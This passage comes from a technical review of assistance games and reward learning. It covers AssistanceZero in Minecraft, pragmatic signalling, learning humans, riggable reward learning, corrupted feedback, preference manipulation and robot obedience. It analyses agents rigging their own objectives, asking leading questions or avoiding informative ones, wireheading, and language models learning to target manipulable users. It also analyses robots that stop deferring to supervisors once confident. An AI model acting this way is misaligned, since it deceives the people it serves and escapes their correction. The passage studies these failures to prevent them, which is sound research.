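Alternating between the two modules, so that the robot updates its beliefs after every step, wouldn't fix this. The robot would still make the cherry crust because it would plan the first step as if no answer were coming.

Combining planning with learning also affects which questions the robot asks. Shah imagines a new household robot whose only goal is to learn θ. It asks Alice when she likes to eat dinner, what color she would paint her house, and where she would hide if aliens arrived from Mars. All her answers would be informative. An assistive robot also predicts which situations are likely to come up, so it asks about aliens only if a landing seems likely.

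The third advantage is that the robot can learn from Alice's behavior while there is still time to help. If she starts collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl and the egg beater. A robot with separate modules could watch her bake one pie and help with the next. Shah points out that the paper describes what an optimal agent would do, but not how to build one.

### Building houses in Minecraft

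For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in very small worlds. *AssistanceZero* tackles a much larger one, in which a human and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of Minecraft. The world is an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and each position is empty or holds one of nine types of block. Only the human sees a blueprint of the house. Both players gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 for each incorrect one. The houses are ones that people built in an earlier study, and the researchers kept some out of training to use in tests.

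There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, too many for the assistant to store a probability for each one, so a neural network predicts the probability of each block type at each position. These predictions are enough to calculate the average reward for placing or removing a block, because the total reward is a sum over blocks. For example, placing a block that is right with probability p earns 2p − 1 on average, which is positive if p is above one half.

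The same network predicts what the human will do next, suggests actions for the assistant and estimates future reward. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, then simulates possible continuations. After each simulated human action, the search recalculates the probabilities of the blocks and uses the updated average reward R̄_t, so it can take into account what the human is likely to reveal.

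An assistant trained with the basic form of PPO, a common reinforcement learning method that learns a policy directly from reward, built none of the house. Early in training, it learned mainly that placing blocks tends to lose reward when the house is unknown, so it did almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped a little, but the paper warns that such an assistant might have an incentive to stop the human from building so that it could do the work itself.

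The table gives results with simulated humans on new houses. One simulated human imitates recorded players, and the other combines imitation with planning. The "autocomplete" assistant uses a model to predict human actions and acts only when it is confident. The "imitation" assistant starts from the same model and then learns to copy an expert human helper.

| Simulated human | Assistant | House completed | Human's block actions | Share built by assistant |
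|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation | Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitation and planning | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation and planning | Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation and planning | Imitation | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Imitation and planning | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

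Sixteen people then built houses with real controls. After a practice round, each built the same house four times: alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in random order and without knowing which assistant was which. They needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation assistant and 4.0 for the human expert.

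The participants were particularly impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When it had built walls too tall and the human broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the rest. The paper describes this behavior but doesn't measure how often it happened.

A simplified calculation shows why an uncertain assistant would behave this way. Suppose the assistant assigns probability 0.7 to Alice wanting a wall four blocks tall and 0.3 to her wanting one three blocks tall, so it builds the fourth row. Alice then breaks a block in that row. The probability that she would do this is 0.5 if she wants three rows, but only 0.02 if she wants four, since it would then be a mistake. The assistant's probability for three rows rises to 0.91, and removing each of the other blocks in the top row now earns about 0.83 on average. An assistant that treated the original average reward as certain would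 still value Alice's block at 0.4, so it would put the block back.

### Did uncertainty cause the behavior?

We can't answer this question by comparing AssistanceZero with the other assistants, because they differ from it in many ways. The imitation assistant learned from only nine recorded sessions with the expert helper, while AssistanceZero practiced in simulation and was trained with the true blueprint as its target. The autocomplete assistant also acts on probabilities, holding back when it isn't confident about what the human will do. The researchers also didn't compare AssistanceZero with a full version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they considered hard to apply to a two-player game.

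Removing the network's memory reduced the assistant's share of the house from 25.2 to −0.6 percent, so it did slightly more harm than good. The assistant could still see the unfinished house and which player had last changed each position, but it couldn't combine clues from earlier steps. This suggests that collecting evidence about the house is essential, though memory might also help in other ways, such as keeping track of the human's habits.

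Another test removed a penalty that stops the network's predictions from following the most recent training houses too closely. The assistant's share fell to 18.1 percent. We would expect this drop if good probabilities matter, but the margins of error overlap.

To isolate the effect of uncertainty, researchers would need to keep the network and search the same and change only how the assistant uses its beliefs. One version could plan for the most probable house, and another could update its beliefs but plan as if it would learn nothing more. The second version might do nearly as well as the original here, because the assistant can't ask questions and can usually remove a misplaced block. The Minecraft results are good evidence that inferring the goal from human behavior helps, but weaker evidence that planning for future learning does.

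AssistanceZero performs just as well if the search is switched off after training. The assistant then acts directly on the network's output, without calculating an average reward for each option. A designer who looks for an explicit calculation over reward functions could therefore miss behavior that such a calculation produced during training.

The assistants' performance also depended on which of eight simulated humans the researchers trained them with. The simulated humans that chose actions to earn as much reward as possible, with or without some randomness, predicted real players' actions poorly, built much faster than real players, and produced the worst assistants. The exponential model of choice used in the vase and off-switch examples therefore needs checking against real behavior before a robot relies on it.

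### Signals that save time

Two papers from July 2026 address how hard assistance games are to solve. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes games in which a single human action can reveal the goal.

In its example, a human and a robot build one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The human places the third block, and the robot places the fourth. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the robot assigns the wide shape a probability of 0.2.

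A robot that takes actions at face value assumes that the human builds as if she were alone. If she wants the wide shape, she has to place her block at the side. If she wants the tall shape, either position works equally well, so the robot expects her to choose the side half the time. When she places her block at the side, the robot's probability that she wants the wide shape rises from 0.2 to only one third, so it puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. It also completes the tall shape if she places her block on top, so she cannot get the wide shape, however reliably the robot thinks she chooses.

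A pragmatic robot assumes that she takes its reaction into account. The calculation has four steps.

1. Work out what a human who ignores the robot would do under each goal.
2. Work out how a slightly error-prone robot would respond if it took her actions at face value.
3. Work out which action is best for a human who expects that response. With a moderate amount of error, a human who wants the tall shape expects 1.76 if she places her block on top and 1.32 if she places it at the side. A human who wants the wide shape expects −0.24 and 0.68.
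4. Interpret the real human's action accordingly: a block at the side means wide, and a block on top means tall.

The paper proves that this procedure gives an optimal pair of policies if each goal has its own signal and sending it doesn't reduce the reward. In that case, the procedure can find the policies about as quickly as it could if the robot already knew the goal.

The benefit depends on whether the human actually chooses her actions as signals. The table gives the probability of building the right shape in this example.

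| Human | Robot takes actions at face value | Robot treats actions as signals |
|---|---|---|
| Acts as if alone | 80% | 60% |
| Acts to inform the robot | 80% | 100% |

A human who wants the tall shape but isn't thinking about signals places her block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot then builds the wrong shape. The paper acknowledges the concern that pragmatic robots are more sensitive to errors in their model of the human, but argues that they also respond more strongly to what she does, which gives her more control. This is true of a human who wants the wide shape, as she now gets it every time. But the human has to know or guess which signals the robot expects.

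The other paper considers players who start without a shared code. Suppose that each evening Alice wants either fish or mushrooms, equally often, and puts out a red or a blue napkin. With the earlier dinner values, a robot that ignores the napkin does best by making the omelette, which earns 6 every night. If each color stood for a different dish, Alice and the robot would earn 10. Red could mean either fish or mushrooms, as long as both of them used the same code.

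*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning algorithms with guarantees for repeated games of this kind. Checking every pair of strategies is rarely possible, since ten possible preferences and five actions for each player already produce 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, pairs. The algorithms guarantee that the average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair would earn.

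Over T rounds, the total shortfall from this 63 percent grows roughly as T^(3/4), so halving the average shortfall per round takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree in advance on how to translate sequences of human actions into robot strategies, the total grows roughly as √T, so halving the average takes about four times as many rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless RP = NP, which is widely believed to be false.

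These guarantees require stronger assumptions than the usual assistance game. The robot sees the reward after every round, which it never does in the original game. Alice's preferences may change from round to round, but not in response to what has happened in the game. She must also follow an algorithm that works out a joint plan and changes it only rarely, so that the robot has time to adapt. Real people may not follow such an algorithm consistently.

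### A human who is still learning what she wants

An assistance game normally assumes that the human knows θ. But Alice may not know whether she likes durian until she has tried it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) studies a robot that helps someone who is still learning what she likes. In each round, the human suggests an option, the robot picks that option or another one, and the human sees the reward. The robot sees her suggestions but not the rewards.

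If the human already knows her preferences and usually suggests the best option, the robot can pick whatever she has suggested most often. The same rule can fail if she is still learning them. Suppose Alice's first mushroom dish happened to be bad, so now she always suggests fish. The robot concludes that she prefers fish and serves it every night, and she never finds out that she would usually enjoy mushrooms more. Chan and colleagues prove that such a pair can get stuck on the worse option forever.

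A robot that takes into account that the human is still learning what she likes has a reason to serve mushrooms occasionally, even though she hasn't asked for them. If she most often suggests the option with the best average so far, the robot can make sure she tries every option from time to time, less often as the rounds go on, and the pair will settle on the best one in the long run. In one version of the game, the robot could either choose an option itself or let the human choose. The trained robot first explored on her behalf, then watched what she chose, and then kept to the option that seemed best.

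The experiments used simulated humans, four options that each gave a reward of 0 or 1, and 50 rounds. The table gives the change in total reward compared with leaving the human alone.

| How the human learns | Robot with the correct model | Robot that assumes she already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best option so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats an option after a reward, otherwise switches | +3.75 | −1.97 |
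| Picks options in proportion to their chance of being best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favors options that might still turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Learns almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The robot that assumed the human already knew her preferences did harm in four of the five cases. The robot with the correct model helped everyone except the almost optimal learner, who had little room to improve and suffered from the robot's imperfect training.

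The human who repeats an option after a reward and otherwise switches learns poorly because she never settles on the best option, yet the robot helped her most. The robot can infer from her next suggestion exactly whether the last option was rewarded, so it can learn as if it saw the rewards itself. With its help, she fell only 3.5 short of always picking the best option, close to the 3.2 of the best learner working alone. So how well someone chooses on her own is a poor predictor of how much a robot can learn from her.

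Lawrence Chan, who led this study, reviewed it in 2026 in *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*. Chan stands by the main point, that a robot can prevent people from discovering their preferences if it ignores how they learn, but suggests that the setting may be too simple to be interesting and regrets the lack of data from real people. Chan also points out that training a neural network to find the robot's policy avoids the question of how to build a model of human learning into a practical algorithm.

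### Whether language models ask

When a user's instructions are ambiguous, a language model has the same options as the pie-baking robot. It can ask, guess, or start with the work that every interpretation requires. *AssistanceZero* argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback discourages questions because it usually rewards a model for a single highly rated reply, while a question helps only later, when the answer improves the work.

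*Alignment between human and agent* (2025) proposes choosing questions for individual users by their expected value of information, and discusses approximations because the exact value is often too hard to compute. In tests by Dong and colleagues, this rule matched or beat hand-tuned thresholds, which suggests that it helps when developers add it to a language model. The tests don't show whether a model trained in the usual way would follow the rule on its own.

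Counting how often a model asks about ambiguous instructions wouldn't settle this either, since it might have learned to ask whenever a request looks vague. A better test would keep the ambiguity the same and vary the value of the answer. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a table at Luigi's, and there are two restaurants with that name. The agent has more reason to ask if the booking requires a large deposit than if the user can cancel for free. If one restaurant is closed that night, the agent has no reason to ask. A model that asks equally often in all three cases is responding to the wording of the request rather than the value of the answer.

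### How much has changed

In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, Chan judges that assistance games never gained much traction, because they were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings and weren't very fruitful as theory.

The recent results weaken the first reason. AssistanceZero handles an enormous number of goals and helps real people, and the July 2026 papers identify games that computers can solve exactly or approximately in a reasonable time. But each result relies on something that everyday assistance often lacks, such as an exact score for every block, a separate signal for every goal, or a human who follows an algorithm. None shows that developers have started training widely used assistants this way, so Chan's judgment about uptake still seems right.

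How useful the theory is depends partly on what we want from it. The pie, wall and mushroom dinner examples each show a specific mistake a robot makes if it ignores what it could learn from Alice. A designer can check for these mistakes without solving an assistance game.

*AssistanceZero* outlines how developers could train language models with an assistance game. Each message would count as an action, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would then have a reason to ask about anything important the user had left out. It would also have less reason to deceive the user, because the judge would know the real task. The main difficulty may be simulating the user. In Minecraft, 18 recorded sessions were enough to build a useful simulated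 user, but people who ask for advice or write software together can be vague, change their minds and make mistakes in many more ways.

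## When the agent can influence what it learns about its objective

When Alice's robot asks whether she loves fish or mushrooms, her answer is evidence about a taste that she already has and that the robot can't change. Suppose instead that the robot's designers programmed it to adopt whatever objective the first person it asks gives it. That person's answer then determines the objective, so a robot that can choose whom to ask can choose its own objective.

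### Choosing whom to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The first answer fixes the child's reward function. The child can get a reward of 10 under R_B, which rewards becoming a banker, but only 1 under R_D, which rewards becoming a doctor, because that career is harder. If the child knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor", it asks its mother to get the higher reward.

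Now suppose that asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 under both reward functions.

| Parent asked | Value under R_B | Value under R_D | Value under the reward function the child ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Father | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Asking the father is better under both candidate objectives, but the child asks its mother because her answer gives it the easier goal. An agent that was merely uncertain about a fixed objective would never do this, because an action that is worse under every candidate objective is also worse under their average.

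To define the problem, let P(R | h) be the probability that the learning process gives to reward function R after the complete history h. The expected reward function under policy π is

R̄_π = Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) × R

A learning process is riggable if R̄_π depends on the agent's policy, and unriggable if, after any history, R̄_π is the same for every policy. It is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on a fact about the environment that the agent can't change. Observations can then only help the agent discover this fact. Learning in an assistance game with a fixed θ is uninfluenceable.

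The child's learning rule is the same in each row below. Only the parents' answers differ.

| What the parents would say | Average after asking the mother | Average after asking the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same career, equally likely to be either | ½R_B + ½R_D | ½R_B + ½R_D | Uninfluenceable |
| Either career with equal probability, independently | ½R_B + ½R_D | ½R_B + ½R_D | Unriggable but influenceable |
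| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | R_B | R_D | Riggable |

When the parents answer independently, they may disagree. The child's objective then depends on which parent it asks, so there is no right career for it to discover. If it can't predict their answers, it gains nothing by choosing whom to ask. But if it overhears what both would say, it can become a banker whenever at least one of them favors that career. The chance of this is three quarters, so its expected reward rises from 5.5 to 7.75. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* warns that processes of this kind are unstable and generally break down when the agent can gain extra information.

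An agent can manipulate its objective even without changing the average reward function. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and its objective is to win. Before the toss, it can swap the objectives without swapping the sides. It is still equally likely to want white or black to win, so the average reward function is the same. But it now wants its own side to lose, which is much easier to arrange. To rule this out, the agent's actions must also not change the probability of each objective given any other fact, such as which side it will play.

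### Conservation of expected evidence

A Bayesian agent learning about a fixed objective can't expect to change its beliefs on average by gathering evidence. Let b(θ) be its current probability that θ is the objective, and suppose it takes action a and then observes o.

1. The agent expects to see o with probability P(o | a) = Σ_θ P(o | a, θ) × b(θ).
2. After seeing o, its probability for θ is b_o(θ) = P(o | a, θ) × b(θ) / P(o | a).
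3. Its expected future probability is therefore Σ_o P(o | a) × b_o(θ) = b(θ) × Σ_o P(o | a, θ) = b(θ).

The average reward function is a weighted sum of the candidates, so the expected future average equals the present average, whatever the agent does. This is called conservation of expected evidence. Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) calls the corresponding condition for values "conservation of expected ethics".

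Suppose the robot asks a fishmonger what Alice loves. He says "fish" 90 percent of the time if she loves fish, and 70 percent of the time if she loves mushrooms. The robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that she loves fish. This rises to 0.5625 if he says "fish" and falls to 0.25 if he says "mushrooms". The robot expects him to say "fish" 80 percent of the time, so its expected probability after asking is 0.8 × 0.5625 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.5, the same as before. A biased source gives the robot less information, but it doesn't let the robot push its beliefs in a chosen direction.

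The proof uses the same probabilities to predict the observation and to interpret it. Practical systems can break this condition because designers often fix how the system interprets feedback, while the system separately learns what produces that feedback. Suppose the robot's learning rule treats every answer from Alice as 95 percent reliable. The robot has also found that she always says yes when it asks, "You'd like fish, wouldn't you?" Fish is worth 10 if she loves it, but mushrooms are now worth only 8 if she loves them. The robot expects 9.5 from the leading question and 8.55 from a neutral one, so it asks the leading question. The fish it then serves is worth only 5 on average. A consistent Bayesian robot would know that this yes carries no information and would leave its probability that she loves fish at one half.

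*Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a similar fault in a forum bot. The bot earns reward for admitting authorized users, whom it identifies by asking for a password. It can earn more by telling users the password. "Wireheading" means raising the signal that measures success without achieving what it was supposed to measure.

An agent can also resist learning because it judges its future choices by its present values. Armstrong imagines an agent that is equally unsure whether it should bake cakes or kill people, and can produce either one cake or three deaths. If it judges its later actions by its present values, which give each goal equal weight, asking which goal is right is worth 1 and not asking is worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. If it judges them by what it will then know, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks.

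Correcting this calculation isn't enough if the agent already knows the answer will be "cake" but its learning rule keeps its values evenly split until it hears the answer. Asking is then worth 1 and not asking is worth 1.5, so the agent won't ask. A Bayesian agent that knew the answer in advance and trusted it would already value only cake.

### Pointless questions and avoided questions

Armstrong and colleagues reproduced these failures in a world of twelve squares. A simulated robot starts between a pile of money and a stethoscope, with the father one square away and the mother two squares away on the other side. The money is worth 10 under R_B, the stethoscope is worth 1 under R_D, and each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. If the robot asks nobody, its reward function stays at half R_B and half R_D. The experimenters treated the mother's answer as correct and compared this robot with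 a counterfactual one, whose objective is whatever the mother would say if asked.

| What the parents would say | Ordinary robot's best plan | Reward it expects | Reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual robot's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Ask nobody, take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
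| Independent answers | Ask the father, do as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, not known in advance | Ask the father, do as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother is certain to say "banker", the robot still walks over to ask her, because its objective changes only when it hears her answer. When both parents are certain to say "doctor", it avoids them. A designer who counted the robot's questions would therefore think it was eager to learn in the first case and confident in the second, though it knows the answers in both.

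The experimenters wrote the faulty learning rule, so these results don't show how common such rules are. In the row with independent answers, the counterfactual robot does better because the experimenters chose the mother as the authority. If they had chosen the father, the ordinary robot's plan would have been correct.

### Repairs and their costs

Counterfactual objectives take the reward function from a situation the agent can't affect. Armstrong and colleagues explain this with an envelope. If an agent is told to maximize the reward function that someone will write in the envelope in an hour, it can write its own. Writing its own gains it nothing if it is told to maximize the reward function that people would have written had they never turned the agent on. It still has a reason to learn what they would have written, because knowing this helps it choose what to do.

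The designers must specify a default policy, here "stay switched off", under which people would give sensible instructions. The agent must predict what would have happened under that policy. Suppose Alice gives up fish because of something the robot cooked. If the robot had been off, she would still have asked for fish, so it can disregard her new instruction. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it is almost certainly riggable. A designer who wants an uninfluenceable process therefore has to decide a great deal in advance.

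Correction terms instead cancel the shift in the expected reward function. After each action, the designer takes whatever reward function the agent has learned, adds the one it expected before the action, and subtracts the one that the action led it to expect. This makes any learning process unriggable, but it can distort what the agent learns.

Suppose a robot's default is not to ask Alice, in which case it adopts R₁, the reward function under which she loves fish. If it asks, she is equally likely to name either dish, so the expected reward function becomes ½R₁ + ½R₂. The correction is R₁ minus this, which equals ½R₁ − ½R₂.

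| Alice's answer | Reward function after the correction | Fish | Mushrooms | Omelette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fish" | 1.5R₁ − 0.5R₂ | 15 | −5 | 6 |
| "Mushrooms" | 0.5R₁ + 0.5R₂ | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Alice clearly asks for mushrooms, and the robot makes an omelette. The robot has no incentive to rig the average, and it still has a small incentive to ask, since it expects 10.5 if it asks and 10 if it doesn't. But if Alice's answers are true, the robot's dinners are worth 8 to her on average, compared with 10 if it did what she said.

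Indifference methods change the rewards so that the agent gains nothing by influencing a particular event. *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) describes a robot that checks ages at a concert and later serves drinks to anyone with an adult's wristband. The robot gives everyone a wristband so that it can serve more drinks. One fix bases the reward for drinks on whether the person would have a wristband if the robot had checked every ID. Another counts this reward only in the one case in a hundred when a human randomly checks the ID and corrects any mistake, so a robot learning by trial and error would rarely see relevant cases.

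Another method compensates the agent when its objective changes. The agent receives the reward it would have expected under the old objective, minus the reward it expects under the new one. If it would have expected 8 and now expects 3, it receives 5. If it now expects 20, it loses 12. Its expected total is 8 in both cases, so it has no reason to cause or prevent the change.

This compensation removes the robot's incentive to learn along with its incentive to manipulate. A compensated robot assigns Alice's answer about dinner a value of 0, compared with 4 for an ordinary robot, so it won't ask if asking carries even a tiny penalty. It also plans as if its objective will never change. On the meadow, it would build the permanent cabins at once, although waiting a year for Alice's answer would double the expected total. *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* acknowledges that an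 indifferent agent doesn't actively help people correct it.

Even an uninfluenceable objective can give an agent reasons to manipulate people. If the designers fix the objective as "make Alice smile", the robot can't influence what it learns about its objective, but it may drug her to make her smile.

### Corrupted feedback

Feedback can also be wrong without the agent having any motive to distort it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward. A robot that maximizes the reading stays in the shower. A robot that treats the reading only as evidence about the true reward has no incentive to deceive itself, but it may still be unable to tell that the reading is false.

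Everitt and colleagues prove that if any pattern of faults is possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy, so no policy is guaranteed to do well. The proof pairs every world with a mirror world where a state worth r is worth 1 − r and a different fault produces the same readings. The agent behaves identically in both, so whatever it gains in one it loses in the other.

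Assuming that faults are rare doesn't solve the problem. Even if at most two states give false readings, a Bayesian agent can lose up to 1 − 1/n per step in the long run, where n is the number of states that might be faulty. With ten such states, it can lose 0.9 out of a maximum of 1. These are worst-case results. An agent with an accurate prior over faults would still do as well on average as its information allows, but it can't check a state's reward without being in that state.

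Decoupled feedback provides such a check. The robot might learn about the shower while standing in the kitchen, from Alice's behavior, from stories or from a careful human evaluation. If at most q places give false readings, observing a state from more than 2q places is enough, because most of the readings will then be correct. With one faulty place, the robot needs readings from three. This method fails if the error comes from the source rather than the place, as when Alice is wrong about the shower and tells the robot the same thing in every room.

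### When the agent changes what people want

So far, Alice's taste has stayed fixed. If the robot can change it, conservation of expected evidence still applies to the robot's beliefs about what she wanted in the past, but not to its beliefs about what she will want, because its actions help determine that.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting θ change over time, partly in response to the agent. In its main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He doesn't want to see them, so the first one is worth −100, but it turns him into a believer, and each later one is worth 100 to him. A system that adds up his reactions as they happen gets a positive total from the third one onward. Even if the system knows exactly what Bob wants at every moment, the designer still has to decide whether his original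 or his later preferences should count.

| Preferences that count | What the system does | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Those Bob has at each moment | Converts him if it has at least three steps | Overrides what he first wanted |
| Those he has at the end | Converts him even if it has only one step | Ignores what he first wanted entirely |
| Those he has at the start | Leaves him alone, or keeps him a believer if he already is one | Prevents him from changing his mind |
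| All those he could come to have | Nothing | Can rule out helpful influence too |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each can encourage undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be useful. Planning only a short way ahead stops the system from converting Bob when the profit comes later, but it isn't a general solution either. A system that plans one step ahead will choose clickbait because its plan leaves out the later loss of trust.

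Language models can learn this behavior in training. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Averaging results over all users could therefore hide the problem. The experiment shows that training can produce such targeting, but because the users were simulated, it doesn't show how often this happens with real people.

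Work from 2026 treats the problem as unsolved. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for models that adapt to individual users, but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts people's wishes towards its own objectives and then appears to serve those wishes. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers the same question for whole populations, whose norms change while systems adapt to them.

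In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) go further and argue that people partly form their preferences through interaction, including when someone asks about them. For example, people judge a medical treatment more favorably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. If the same is true of Alice's taste in food, any wording of the robot's question will also influence what she wants, and an uninfluenceable process is at best an approximation. Kanwal and Tran propose regulating how AI systems influence preferences, so that changes remain coherent, well informed and acceptable to the person on reflection. The designer would then have to decide how much influence a question may have, as well as how informative its answer will be.

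## How learning shrinks the effect and what uncertainty remains

Suppose Alice has a fixed favorite dish, her robot can't change it, and she keeps answering questions about it. Each answer tends to make the robot more certain, so the differences between an uncertain robot and one that knows her taste should fade. Some fade after one or two answers, but one doesn't fade at all.

### When beliefs settle on the truth

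By Bayes' rule, an observation multiplies the odds between two candidates by the ratio of its probabilities under the two. If Alice's answers are right 80 percent of the time, each answer of "fish" multiplies the odds that she loves fish by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each "mushrooms" divides them by 4. If she loves fish, ten answers include on average eight for fish and two for mushrooms, which together multiply the odds by 4⁶, or about 4,000. If her answers are right only 60 percent of the time, ten typically multiply the odds by just 1.5² = 2.25.

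With finitely many candidates, the posterior concentrates on the true reward function, meaning that its probability approaches 1, under these conditions:

1. The prior gives the true reward function a positive probability.
2. Every other candidate predicts different observations.
3. Informative observations keep arriving.
4. The robot has the right model of how the observations depend on the objective.
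5. The objective stays the same.

If the robot's prior excludes the true reward function, its beliefs may still converge on the candidate that best fits the evidence, leaving the robot certain of a false reward function.

Even when the candidates do predict different behavior, a single observation may not separate them by much. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* calculates the limit for two goals and an action that is best under both. If a perfectly rational person who ignores the robot has k equally good actions under the true goal and m under the other, the probability of the true goal can rise only from b to

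mb / (mb + k(1 − b))

In the block-building example, where k = 1 for the wide shape and m = 2 for the tall one, a block at the side raises the probability of the wide shape to at most 2b/(1 + b). If b is below one third, that probability stays below one half, so the person can't get the wide shape, and the paper calls the robot incorrigible in the short term. Over a series of similar tasks with the same goal, the odds of the wide shape would double each time, so the robot would eventually pursue the right goal. But if k and m are equal because the same actions are best under both goals, the robot never learns which goal is right.

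### How fast each effect fades

In the dinner example, the right dish is worth 10, the wrong one 0 and the omelette 6. The table shows what one more answer is worth as the robot becomes more certain that Alice loves fish.

| Probability that she loves fish | Best dish without asking | Value of a perfect answer | Value of an answer that is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Omelette | 4 | 2 |
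| 0.7 | Fish | 3 | 1 |
| 0.9 | Fish | 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 | Fish | 0.1 | 0 |

In general, if the robot gives one candidate probability p, and acting on that candidate loses at most D when it is wrong, no information can be worth more than (1 − p)D. This limit goes to zero as p approaches 1. The value of an unreliable answer reaches zero before p reaches 1. For example, once the robot is more than about 86 percent sure that Alice wants fish, a single "mushrooms" from her no longer changes the dinner.

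The robot can also lose its reason to keep its options open before it is certain what Alice prefers. In the two-year version of the meadow example, the cabins are permanent and Alice will reveal her preference after the first year. The robot waits if it gives R₁, the candidate under which she enjoys the cabins, a probability of 0.5. If that probability is above 0.6, it builds immediately, even though the chance it assigns to her missing the meadow could still be almost 40 percent.

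Whether learning removes the effect of risk aversion depends on the robot's decision rule. Suppose the eel is worth either 12 or 1, and an omelette is worth 6. A robot that subtracts half the standard deviation from the expected value makes the omelette at even odds, but cooks the eel once it is 70 percent sure that Alice likes it. A worst-case robot makes the omelette until an observation completely rules out the possibility that the eel is worth 1. Noisy evidence never does this, so the robot keeps making the omelette however much evidence it gets.

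In the off-switch game, the robot considers an action worth either 3 or −5. It waits for Alice's permission if her error rate is below min(G, L)/(G + L), where G is the expected gain from good outcomes and L is the expected loss from bad ones.

| Probability that the action is worth 3 | G | L | Most that waiting can gain | Highest error rate at which the robot waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 42% |
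| 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 16% |
| 0.98 | 2.94 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3% |
| 0.998 | 2.994 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.3% |

Once the robot is fairly confident, cutting its remaining doubt tenfold also cuts the error rate it tolerates about tenfold. Critics of assistance games call the end point of this process fully updated deference.

A single approval from a fallible supervisor can be enough to end her supervision. Suppose Alice errs 20 percent of the time and the robot proposes the same action every week, starting from a probability of 0.7. In the first week it waits for her decision, and she lets it go ahead. Her approval raises the probability to 0.90, which lowers the error rate the robot tolerates to 15 percent, below Alice's 20 percent. If it considers each week on its own, it acts without asking from the second week on. A robot that planned over many weeks might ask for longer, because each answer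 would also help it later. Benavoli and colleagues left the repeated game to future work.

### Obedience over time

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, worked out what happens when a robot learns from the orders it receives. In their model, a supervision POMDP, the human orders an action, and the robot then takes that action or a different one. The reward is a weighted sum of features of the situation and the action. Only the human knows the weights θ, but the human sometimes gives the wrong order. For most of the analysis, they assume that the robot's actions don't affect which situation comes next, so it has no reason to experiment.

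Obedience is the probability that the robot follows the current order. The autonomy advantage is the reward the robot expects from its own choice minus the reward from following the order. A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, so a robot has to disobey sometimes to do better.

1. Theorem 1: the optimal robot acts on the posterior mean of θ, and its autonomy advantage is never negative. The averaging theorem applies within each step, since nothing the robot does will teach it more. Obeying every order is one of the policies it could have chosen, so the best policy can't do worse.
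2. Theorem 2: if the robot's estimate of θ converges to the truth, its autonomy advantage approaches the largest possible one, and its obedience approaches the probability that the human's order is optimal. A robot that knows θ picks the best action whatever the order is, so it obeys only when the two coincide.
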